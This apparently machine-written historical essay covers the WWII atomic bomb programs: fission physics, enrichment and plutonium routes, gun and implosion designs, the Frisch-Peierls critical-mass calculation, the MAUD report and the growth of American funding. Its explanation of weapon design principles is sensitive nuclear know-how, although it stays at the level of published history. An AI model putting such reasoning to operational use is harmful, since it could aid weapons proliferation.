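# Competing atomic bomb programs of the Second World War and the scale of investment behind the first weapons

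## What a country needed to build an atomic bomb in 1939

An atomic bomb gets its explosive energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. During the Second World War, scientists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union studied how to make one, and in August 1945 the United States used two against Japan. All five countries started from the same published physics, but a bomb had many other requirements, from a few ideas that were easy to miss to factories so large that many physicists doubted anyone could build them. The countries differed in how many of these requirements they could meet.

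### Fission, the chain reaction and critical mass

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus, and found barium among the products. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, and physicists had not expected a neutron to change a nucleus so much. Hahn wrote about the result to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague who had fled the Nazis that summer and was working in Stockholm. Over Christmas Meitner and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. According to the American Physical Society's *December 1938*, they calculated that the two fragments together weighed less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. By Einstein's formula E = mc², this missing mass is equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts,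 an enormous energy for a single atom.

Hahn and Strassmann's paper came out in January 1939. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939), published in *Nature* on 11 February, gave the physical explanation of how the nucleus divides, a process Frisch named fission. From then on, every country with competent physicists could get the first requirement for a bomb, an understanding of fission, from published papers.

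Splitting one nucleus releases too little energy for anyone to notice. Toby Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a useful explosion requires scaling the process up by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A chain reaction can do this, because each nucleus that splits causes at least one more to split, and so the fission sustains itself. Fission in uranium releases neutrons, usually two or more, and each of them can split another nucleus. If every fission caused two more, the number of fissions would double with each generation, and after about eighty generations the total would roughly equal the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

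The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet. Once the news of fission was out, it could no longer be kept secret. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction independently within about a week, and in April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that uranium gave off enough neutrons to sustain one.

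Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material before they can split a nucleus, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A small lump has a large surface for its volume and loses too many neutrons to keep the reaction going. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that sustains a chain reaction in a given arrangement. Using denser metal, or a heavy shell that reflects neutrons back inward, lowers the critical mass. A bomb has to keep its material below the critical condition until firing and then push it well past that point very quickly.

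### Why a bomb needs fast neutrons and nearly pure material

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. The two are isotopes, varieties of the same element with different numbers of neutrons and so slightly different weights. By March 1940, John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010).

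An atomic bomb must use fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, but neutrons leave a fission at high speed, and slowing them takes so long that the heat of the first fissions would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. In natural uranium, most fast neutrons meet uranium-238, which they can sometimes split but which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A country therefore needed nearly pure uranium-235, or another material that behaved like it.

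Although this reasoning is short, trained physicists missed it for a surprisingly long time. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, credit Frisch with the first clear understanding in early 1940, which he and Rudolf Peierls explained in a memorandum for the British government. Gosling treats the need for fast neutrons as common knowledge in America by then, but also reports that in May 1941 an expert committee advising Washington still discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons.

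### Enriching uranium

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate them, and every available method exploited a difference in mass of little more than one percent. A single pass achieves almost nothing, and a plant has to repeat the operation over and over. Physicists considered four methods:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through membranes with millions of microscopic holes, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more often. The great difficulty was to manufacture a membrane fine enough for the job that could also withstand the gas.
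- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply and so steers it into a separate collector. The instrument already existed in laboratories, but by Gosling's figure a single one of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.
- Thermal diffusion holds liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall and rises. The method could not reach weapons grade by itself, and the American plant took uranium only from 0.7 to 0.86 percent, as Popp and colleagues note.
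- A centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder, so that the heavier isotope moves outward and the lighter one collects near the axis. The American chemist Harold Urey estimated that a kilogram a day of very pure uranium-235 would take 40,000 to 50,000 machines, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*.

### Making plutonium

The second route avoids isotope separation. In 1939 the periodic table ended with uranium, element 92. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns first into element 93, neptunium, and then into element 94, which the chemist Glenn Seaborg identified at Berkeley in February 1941 and later named plutonium. By May Seaborg had measured how readily plutonium-239 splits and got a figure 1.7 times that for uranium-235. So uranium-238, the common isotope, could be converted into an explosive even though it was useless as one itself. Because plutonium is a different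 element from uranium, chemists can separate the two by chemical means.

Making plutonium in quantity takes a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction runs at a steady, controlled rate. A reactor does not have to explode, so it can use slow neutrons. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The two serious candidates were graphite and heavy water.

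Graphite, a form of carbon, was an ordinary industrial product, but a reactor needed graphite much purer than the usual grade because traces of boron and other impurities absorb neutrons. Heavy water, made with the heavier isotope of hydrogen, is an excellent moderator and allows a smaller reactor. According to Ord, a reactor needed one or two tons of uranium with heavy water and about fifty with graphite. However, heavy water makes up only about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water, and the only large plant producing it was in Norway.

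The layout also mattered, because a uniform mixture of natural uranium and either moderator will not sustain a reaction. In July 1939 Szilard arrived at the efficient arrangement, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator.

A country with a working reactor still had to make and extract enough plutonium for a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, a reactor produces about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a 100-megawatt reactor would need some 80 days to make the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, while a 300-kilowatt reactor, the size of the first American heavy-water reactor, would need more than 70 years. Only a very small fraction of the used fuel has turned into plutonium, and the fuel is intensely radioactive, so workers had to extract the metal by remote control from behind thick concrete walls.

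### Gun and implosion

Once a country had enough uranium-235, the bomb itself was fairly simple. A gun-type bomb fires one subcritical piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. Uranium-235 gives off few stray neutrons, so the pieces have time to come together before a chain reaction starts.

A gun-type bomb brings its pieces together too slowly for plutonium made in a reactor. Some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. These would start the chain reaction while the pieces were still approaching each other, and the bomb would fizzle. Shorter irradiation keeps the proportion of plutonium-240 down, but removing it was practically impossible.

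The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which high explosive surrounds a subcritical sphere of plutonium and squeezes it inward until its higher density makes it supercritical. The many detonators must fire within about a microsecond of each other, and carefully shaped charges must focus the blast toward the center. Popp and colleagues call implosion the most difficult problem that Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, solved. Implosion also greatly reduced the amount of fissile material needed. The Nagasaki bomb used about a tenth as much as the uranium gun bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

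### Ideas, money and labor

Ord arranged these requirements in a chart that works like a logical formula, in which some groups of steps are all necessary and others are alternatives. In compressed form:

- Atomic bomb = fission AND chain reaction AND major political commitment AND (uranium bomb OR plutonium bomb)
- Uranium bomb = idea of a fast-neutron bomb AND natural uranium AND one enrichment method AND gun design
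- Plutonium bomb = idea of a plutonium bomb AND efficient reactor layout AND natural uranium AND (graphite OR heavy water) AND working reactor AND chemical separation AND implosion design

Four enrichment methods and two moderators give six complete paths to a bomb, or five without thermal diffusion, which Ord includes only for completeness. The chart grades each step by difficulty. "Easy" steps took almost any major power less than a year. The top grade, "extreme", covers both many years of scientific research worldwide and the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

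Ord uses "insight" for sudden progress by highly talented people and "grind" for steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less skilled labor. The discovery of fission is the purest example of insight. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken up, but almost everyone ignored the idea. The ideas for the fast-neutron bomb and the reactor lattice were also insights. They cost almost nothing, yet a program that lacked one of them could spend years on the wrong problem. Implosion needed both rare expertise and a large laboratory.

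Physicists understood the principles of enrichment by 1940, and the remaining work was engineering and repetition on a huge scale. Enrichment absorbed about 60 percent of the American budget, compared with 8 percent for all scientific work. These shares do not measure difficulty. Ord argues that scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find, and that no country could acquire many more of the best ones before the war ended.

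Some steps are hard to classify. Ord attributes the German rejection of graphite to an incorrect measurement, perhaps caused by impure samples. Popp and colleagues reply that the measurement was correct for the graphite Germany had, which contained more impurities than the American kind. If they are right, Germany's problem was at least partly industrial. There is a similar dispute about the centrifuge. Ord notes that small teams made it work after the war with existing engineering techniques, and infers that the wartime teams had committed too early to a poor design. Popp and colleagues credit the later success to a materials program that took many years. Ord may well be right that a working machine was within reach, but a plant needed thousands of them, and the war left little time to build one.

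A country also needed political commitment, because its government had to pay for the plants before anyone could prove they would produce a bomb. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays its bid, whether or not it wins.

### The size of the jump

The usual measure of an explosive's strength is its relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, has a factor of about 1.8.

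The Nagasaki bomb, known as Fat Man, exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT and weighed about 4.67 tons:

21,000 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 4,500

*"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, gives rounder figures of 20,000 tons of TNT and a weight of 10,000 pounds, which put the factor at about 4,400. With either set of figures, the factor rose about 2,500-fold over hexanitrobenzene in a single step.

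The calculation uses the weight of the whole bomb, including the casing and high explosive, whereas the figures for chemical explosives use the weight of the explosive alone. This understates the atomic bomb's relative power, though the research group AI Impacts calls the understatement modest in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Its size depends on which weight is used, and counting only the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium would give a factor of about 3.4 million. Comparing whole bombs is fairer. The Manhattan Project also built "pumpkin bombs", practice weapons of nearly the same shape as Fat Man, which carried about 2.9 tons of a conventional explosive a third stronger than TNT. Fat Man's explosion was roughly 5,500 times as large as a pumpkin bomb's.

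Explosive power per kilogram grew a little more than threefold between gunpowder, around the year 800, and hexanitrobenzene in 1942. At that exponential rate, according to AI Impacts, the 2,500-fold jump that followed would have taken about seven thousand years. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than three thousand years. AI Impacts found no clear sign of a similar jump in explosive power per dollar.

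### The five national programs

The American program began with a small advisory committee in October 1939 and grew in 1942 into the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. In Britain, the MAUD Committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb could be built during the war, and from late that year the work continued under the code name Tube Alloys. German scientists pursued fission research from 1939 in the Uranverein, or "Uranium Club", but never got beyond experiments. Japan ran two research projects, the Army's Ni-Go and the Navy's F-Go, amid growing shortages. The Soviet Union cut back its early work after the German invasion of 1941 and resumed it in 1943 at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

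## The slow American start and the British calculation that ended it, 1939–1941

The United States government had a committee on uranium by October 1939, half a year before Britain set up the MAUD Committee. Two years later it had approved only about $300,000 for the work. Refugee physicists had warned Washington from the start that Germany might build a bomb, but American officials had little reason to believe that anyone could finish one during the war. British scientists gave them a reason in the summer of 1941, based on a calculation that two physicists in Birmingham had made more than a year earlier.

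### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi, by then in New York, to talk to its representatives. The representatives asked to be told of any further progress, but nothing else came of the meeting, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the American government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

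That summer Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein, and in August Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt with Szilard's help. As Gosling recounts, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium would probably yield large amounts of power, that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the President, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

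Roosevelt appointed Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, to head an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee, which included one Army officer and one Navy officer, first met on 21 October 1939. On 1 November it told Roosevelt that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided the first $6,000 in February 1940.

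In *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960), Szilard recalled that he and his colleagues had gone to Washington for official recognition, which would have helped them raise private funds, and that the subject of a grant came up through "a comedy of errors". The $6,000 grant would buy a few tons of graphite, far less than he wanted. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), a memorandum to Briggs five days after the first meeting, Szilard described a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it.

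When the committee met again on 28 April 1940, its members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They generally agreed that the American work should go faster, but made no definite recommendation because Fermi's group at Columbia was about to finish measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The result came in May and was encouraging. In June a group of scientific advisers asked for about $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for materials.

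Before anyone acted on this request, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that organized science for the war. Vannevar Bush, head of the Carnegie Institution, chaired it. He took over Briggs's committee, removed its military members and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This kept out Szilard, Wigner and Fermi, who knew the subject best, although the committee still consulted some of them. Columbia got its $40,000 contract in November 1940, nearly five months after the request.

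By November 1941 Bush's organization had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000. Smyth compares this with the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar and had an approved budget of several million dollars. So Bush could get large sums for work he expected to matter in the war, but he did not yet expect uranium to matter.

### A program aimed at reactors

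American researchers were mainly trying to find out whether a chain reaction would run in natural uranium with a moderator. Smyth lists this first among the questions that guided the work from the summer of 1940, ahead of separating uranium-235 on a large scale. The order was partly sensible, because anyone with enough graphite and uranium could test a reactor, while nobody had a large enough sample of uranium-235 to show how it behaved with fast neutrons. A reactor might drive a ship, but it was far too big to serve as a bomb. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

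Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began to press for a faster program. His laboratory had just identified plutonium, which linked reactors directly to bombs. Lawrence won over the physicist Karl Compton, who warned Bush that Germany was surely making progress, that the British were ahead and that Briggs was too slow. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, found money for the plutonium work, and asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review. Karl's brother Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, led the review.

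The review of 17 May 1941 was cautious about bombs, though it did ask for more money. Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, called for an intensified effort over the next six months and considered three military uses:

- Aircraft could scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, but not before 1943.
- A reactor could power submarines and other ships, at least three years after the first chain reaction.
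- A bomb made of uranium-235 or plutonium could have enormous power, but was hardly to be expected before 1945.

Compton still described only slow-neutron reactions. He wanted research on isotope separation to continue, but thought it less urgent than experiments combining ordinary uranium with graphite, beryllium or heavy water. Under these priorities, more money would have gone mostly to reactors.

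Bush wanted to know whether uranium research would produce anything useful if the United States soon went to war. The panel could not promise that, so he added engineers to it and asked again. On 11 July the enlarged panel endorsed the first report but acknowledged that it could not promise immediate applications. A week later the National Defense Research Committee approved $267,000 for the research.

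### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, moved to the University of Birmingham in the summer of 1939. There he worked with Rudolf Peierls, a theorist from Berlin. Both were enemy aliens under British law. The authorities still let them study nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar, as Mark Chadwick (2021) explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*.

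Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass in a fast-neutron reaction but had put no numbers into it. Physicists were still thinking mostly of ordinary uranium. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the French physicist Francis Perrin wrote to Peierls about such calculations in January 1940, and Peierls thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and that even then the reaction would die out. In February Frisch asked him what would happen with pure uranium-235.

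In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) began by ruling out a bomb that relied on slow neutrons. A neutron needs about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and hit a nucleus, so such a bomb would blow itself apart with no more force than ordinary explosives.

With pure uranium-235 there was no need to slow the neutrons. No one had measured how often fast neutrons split this isotope, but on theoretical grounds Frisch and Peierls expected almost every collision to cause fission. They expressed this as a fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimeters, or 10 barns.

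The cross-section determines how far a neutron travels on average before it splits a nucleus, a distance called the mean free path. Frisch and Peierls took a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter for the metal, which means about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimeter. They also assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei along the way. On these assumptions Peierls's formula puts the critical radius at 0.8 times the mean free path:

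Mean free path = 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

Critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

Critical mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

This was a little over a pound. Frisch and Peierls suggested about a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

They then asked how much energy such a sphere would release before it blew itself apart. A fast neutron crosses 2.6 centimeters in a few billionths of a second, so by their estimate the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every four billionths of a second. They arrived at this formula:

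E ≈ 0.2 × M × (r/τ)² × (√(r/r₀) − 1)

M is the mass of the uranium, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e. The energy is zero at the critical radius and rises steeply above it. For a 4.7-kilogram sphere with twice the critical radius, the formula gives an energy equal to about 10,000 tons of TNT. Apart from the numerical factor, the formula is the same as the one Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman developed at Los Alamos, according to *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021). The result was within about a factor of two of the yields of both bombs used in the war, but this was partly luck, since the Hiroshima bomb contained more than ten times as much uranium.

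Frisch and Peierls proposed making the sphere in two parts and bringing them together quickly. They suggested separating the uranium-235 by thermal diffusion, with about 100,000 tubes producing 100 grams a day. In a shorter part for officials, they wrote that the bomb would probably destroy the center of a big city and that the radioactivity would kill people well beyond it. They also feared that Germany might be working on the same idea, though Ord finds no sign that German scientists ever considered a fast-neutron bomb.

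The largest mistake was the cross-section. The modern value is 1.2 barns, and a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 becomes critical at about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times their figure. Mark Chadwick suspects that a French measurement of 10 to 11 barns misled them. It covered all collisions between fast neutrons and natural uranium, most of which do not cause fission.

Other errors partly offset this one. The critical mass varies with the cube of the mean free path, so the cross-section error alone would have made the answer almost 600 times too small. But Frisch and Peierls also used too low a density and ignored scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer, and both errors made the answer too large. With the right cross-section and nothing else changed, they would have got about 350 kilograms. That figure might have ended the pursuit of a bomb, since nobody had yet separated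 even a gram of uranium-235, so the cross-section error may well have helped the project.

Frisch and Peierls were also too hopeful about thermal diffusion, which the MAUD Committee later rejected. Their main argument still held, since an aircraft could carry even 46 kilograms. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), the physicist Cameron Reed calls their estimate of the critical mass far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound.

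### The MAUD report

Mark Oliphant, the Australian who ran the Birmingham physics department, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on science in air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a committee. The rules on refugees kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee, so Thomson had to bring them in as consultants (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*).

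James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the MAUD Committee, soon doubted the fission cross-section of 10 barns that Frisch and Peierls had assumed for uranium-235. He knew of a 1939 American measurement that implied only about 0.4 barns. He suspected that the first figure was too high and the second too low, and he was right about both. In 1940 and 1941 he and Frisch measured the cross-section with the cyclotron at Liverpool. Their results raised the estimated critical mass, but it was still in kilograms.

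The MAUD Committee finished its report on a uranium bomb in July 1941. The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they now thought a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, they described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

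The MAUD Committee also worked out how to make and deliver the weapon. A gun weighing no more than a ton would fire the two pieces of uranium together, so a modern bomber could carry it. A gaseous diffusion plant costing roughly £5 million would produce about a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. Imperial Chemical Industries, after consulting an engineer from the firm Metropolitan-Vickers, thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

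The committee admitted that the inability to test the principle on a small scale was a serious difficulty. A sphere below the critical mass would not explode, and even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money, so the government would have to rely on the calculation. The bomb was ready more than a year and a half later than the committee predicted, and the Hiroshima bomb needed several times as much uranium as it had estimated. But the committee was right about the physics of the gun bomb and about gaseous diffusion, which became the main method of American enrichment.

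### From Briggs's safe to the White House

British and American scientists had exchanged information since the fall of 1940, and Briggs received the MAUD Committee's reports. When Oliphant flew to Washington in the summer of 1941 to ask why nobody had answered them, he found that Briggs had locked the reports in a safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant described Briggs as "this inarticulate and unimpressive man", according to the Nuclear Museum. He then went to Lawrence and told him what the British had found. In September Lawrence discussed the findings in Chicago with Arthur Compton and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who worked closely with Bush. They agreed to push the program forward, and several people passed this view on to Bush.

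Bush and Conant had seen a draft of the British report before Oliphant arrived, so Briggs had not kept the news from Washington. Their liaison office in London forwarded the draft in July, and Gosling dates its arrival to only days after the disappointing second Academy review. Ord gives Oliphant and Lawrence much of the credit for the American commitment. The dates support a more modest claim, that Oliphant got the result to scientists who would argue for it and had not heard it from Briggs.

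Thomson gave Conant the official report on 3 October. On 9 October Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, described the British findings and stressed how uncertain the predictions were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development and to explore construction needs with the Army. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but he needed further permission from Roosevelt before beginning production. Roosevelt said he could find a way to pay for it.

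Bush had asked for a third Academy review to check the critical mass and destructive power, but had not waited for it. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered it on 6 November. Compton's panel now wrote that quickly bringing together enough uranium-235 would produce an immensely destructive explosion, and called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It put the mass needed between 2 and 100 kilograms, because it could not tell whether the fast-neutron cross-section was nearer 0.5 barns or 3. A separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and other work perhaps $30 million.

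The panel expected much less damage from each kilogram than the British did, about 30 tons of TNT against roughly 160. In May it had thought bombs unlikely before 1945, and it now expected them in three or four years, which was hardly sooner. But its confidence had grown considerably. It now had a mechanism that worked with fast neutrons, a range for the mass and a cost estimate, and it wanted engineers to take over isotope separation.

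The British and American reviews were not fully independent, although Smyth treats them as such because Compton's panel did not receive the MAUD report. The panel's calculation of the bomb's efficiency relied partly on a secret British manuscript, and its members knew of a British estimate of the blast. The agreement between the reviews was still useful to Bush, who sent the panel's review to Roosevelt on 27 November.

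### The decisions of 1941 and 1942

On 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, members of the uranium committee learned that Bush was enlarging and reorganizing the work. He put Lawrence in charge of electromagnetic separation and plutonium, Arthur Compton in charge of chain reactions and bomb theory, and the chemist Harold Urey in charge of diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water. The engineer Eger Murphree was to oversee engineering studies and pilot plants. On 18 December Lawrence got $400,000 for electromagnetic separation, more than the government had approved for all its uranium projects up to November.

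Roosevelt returned Bush's November report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK". In March Bush told him that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". By May the program leaders had four ways of producing bomb material and could not tell which was best. They recommended moving all four to pilot plants and production planning as fast as possible, whatever the cost.

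Bush sent his next report to the administration on 13 June, according to his later memorandum *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), and Roosevelt approved the plan that month. The proposed 1943 budget included about $54 million for the Army Corps of Engineers, which would take over construction, and about $30 million for Bush's scientists to spend on research and pilot plants. This was the first budget on an industrial scale, but the Army moved slowly. The project's first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, and within two days he had secured the site and a higher priority for scarce materials.

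In November Groves and Conant persuaded the project's governing committee to drop the centrifuge and take gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium reactors straight to full scale. None of these methods had yet produced enough material for a bomb. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work, but DuPont told him that mass production by 1945 was possible only under the best of circumstances and that it thought the chances were low. On 1 December Groves ordered DuPont to begin design and construction. Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

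On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, based on a report in which Bush itemized about $500 million. This approval has the best claim to be the real American commitment. Roosevelt had expressly kept the decision on production for himself in October 1941, and the June 1942 plan left him room to stop after pilot plants and early construction. The December approval gave the permission he had withheld and committed roughly six times as much money as the June plan. Gosling argues that no single decision created the American project, and that this one followed from commitments Roosevelt had made by January 1942, which is a fair description of the administration's intentions. Ord starts the period of major commitment in September 1942, with Groves's appointment and the new priority, but the choice of date makes little difference to the sums.

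By Ord's count, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after, 120 times as much. Most of the $15 million was spent near the end of the first period. The government had approved only $300,000 by November 1941, about $12,000 for each month since the Uranium Committee first met. If the rest was spent over the next ten months, spending averaged about $1.5 million a month, compared with $50 million a month after September 1942. These averages are rough, since the first is based on approvals and the others on spending, but they show two large increases, one as the program turned to an all-out search for a bomb and another as it began to build factories.

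### What prompted the change

Fear of Germany cannot explain the timing of the American effort. Einstein warned Roosevelt in August 1939, and the committee knew about the uranium work in Berlin by April 1940, yet the response was a few thousand dollars and then a $40,000 contract. But once a favorable calculation led Bush to believe that a bomb could be ready during the war, that fear made the work much more urgent, because Germany had discovered fission and had started early.

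The plutonium research at Berkeley had more bearing on the decision. Lawrence used Seaborg's results, obtained between February and May 1941, to press for more money, and Conant later named Lawrence's plutonium proposal alongside the British findings as an influence on the government. But Compton's panel already knew about plutonium when it wrote the May review, and Bush was still unconvinced in July. Plutonium had a greater effect on the program of 1942, which pursued it against the MAUD Committee's advice.

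The British result is the explanation that best fits the dates. Bush received the draft in July and was presenting its conclusions to the President by 9 October, before the Academy had confirmed anything. Unlike the Academy's first two reports, the draft described a bomb that an aircraft could carry and projected that it could be ready before the war ended. The United States might have reached the same point without it. Smyth records that new measurements of uranium-235 and growing confidence in isotope separation were among Compton and Lawrence's reasons for wanting a third review that September. The British calculation may therefore have saved the Americans months rather than years, but even a few months mattered because the first bombs were ready only in the last weeks of the war.

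The decisions of October and 6 December 1941 preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the attack probably greatly increased the size of the program that followed. In October Roosevelt had agreed to research and a cost estimate, and every larger approval came after the country was at war. In peacetime he would have found it much harder to spend $500 million in secret on three processes not yet proven at full scale.

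## Why Britain judged that it could not build the plant alone, 1941–1943

In the summer of 1941, British physicists understood the atomic bomb better than anyone else, and Churchill's government decided to try to build one. In August 1943, Churchill signed an agreement that left the large plants to the United States. Between those dates, British officials had learned that an enrichment plant would be much bigger than the MAUD Committee had thought, and that they could spare little labor and steel for it.

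### The £5 million plant

The MAUD Committee estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant would cost £5 million, or $20 million at the fixed wartime rate of four dollars to the pound. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than forty times as much. He describes the British plant as able to supply ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee expected three a month, which is roughly what a plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day could supply if each bomb needed 11 kilograms.

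At the end of the war the American plants were making enough enriched uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. That bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, so the plants were producing a little over 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 a day. The planned output of the British plant was slightly higher, so a larger American output does not explain the difference in cost.

The British estimate was lower than the American cost partly because the Americans built three kinds of enrichment plant, while the MAUD Committee priced only one. But going by the budget shares Ord gives, the American diffusion plant alone cost roughly $450 million to build, more than twenty times the British figure, and it depended on the electromagnetic plant for the last stage of enrichment.

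The committee also greatly underestimated running costs, which it put at $1.4 million per bomb. Ord calculates that the Americans spent $97 million, about 70 times as much. However, the American bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had planned for, so its estimate per kilogram was too low by a factor of roughly 12 to 14.

The committee members admitted that much work remained. They had not tested even a 20-stage model of the plant, and they still had to develop a way to make uranium hexafluoride in bulk. They assumed that they would meet no major unforeseen difficulties, and wrote that the process did not "appear unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". The £5 million figure was in effect the cost of a plant that worked the first time, and it did not cover a second method in case the first failed.

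Later estimates were all higher:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Diffusion, 1 kg a day | $20 million |
| November 1941 | Compton's panel | Isotope separation | $50–100 million |
| Late 1942 | American program leaders | Diffusion, 1 kg a day | $150 million |
| 1943 | British officials | Diffusion, 1 kg a day | Up to $200 million |
| 1945 | Approximate actual cost | American diffusion plant | $450 million |

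The late 1942 figure comes from an American program report held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The report also raised the estimated size of the bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25, so a plant of a given size would yield fewer bombs.

### Tube Alloys and the American offer

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, urged him to go ahead with the atomic bomb. On 30 August 1941 Churchill wrote to his Chiefs of Staff that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. The Chiefs of Staff recommended immediate action with the highest priority. Churchill's note appears in H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945), a British government pamphlet issued after Hiroshima.

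The government's scientific advisers already doubted that the main plant belonged in Britain. In September a committee under Lord Hankey reviewed the MAUD report and recommended a pilot plant in Britain and a full-scale plant in Canada, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oliphant wanted to move all the industrial work across the Atlantic. The MAUD Committee itself had discussed moving the main development work to America, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), a short account based on Margaret Gowing's official history. So British scientists were looking to North America when they still thought the plant would cost £5 million.

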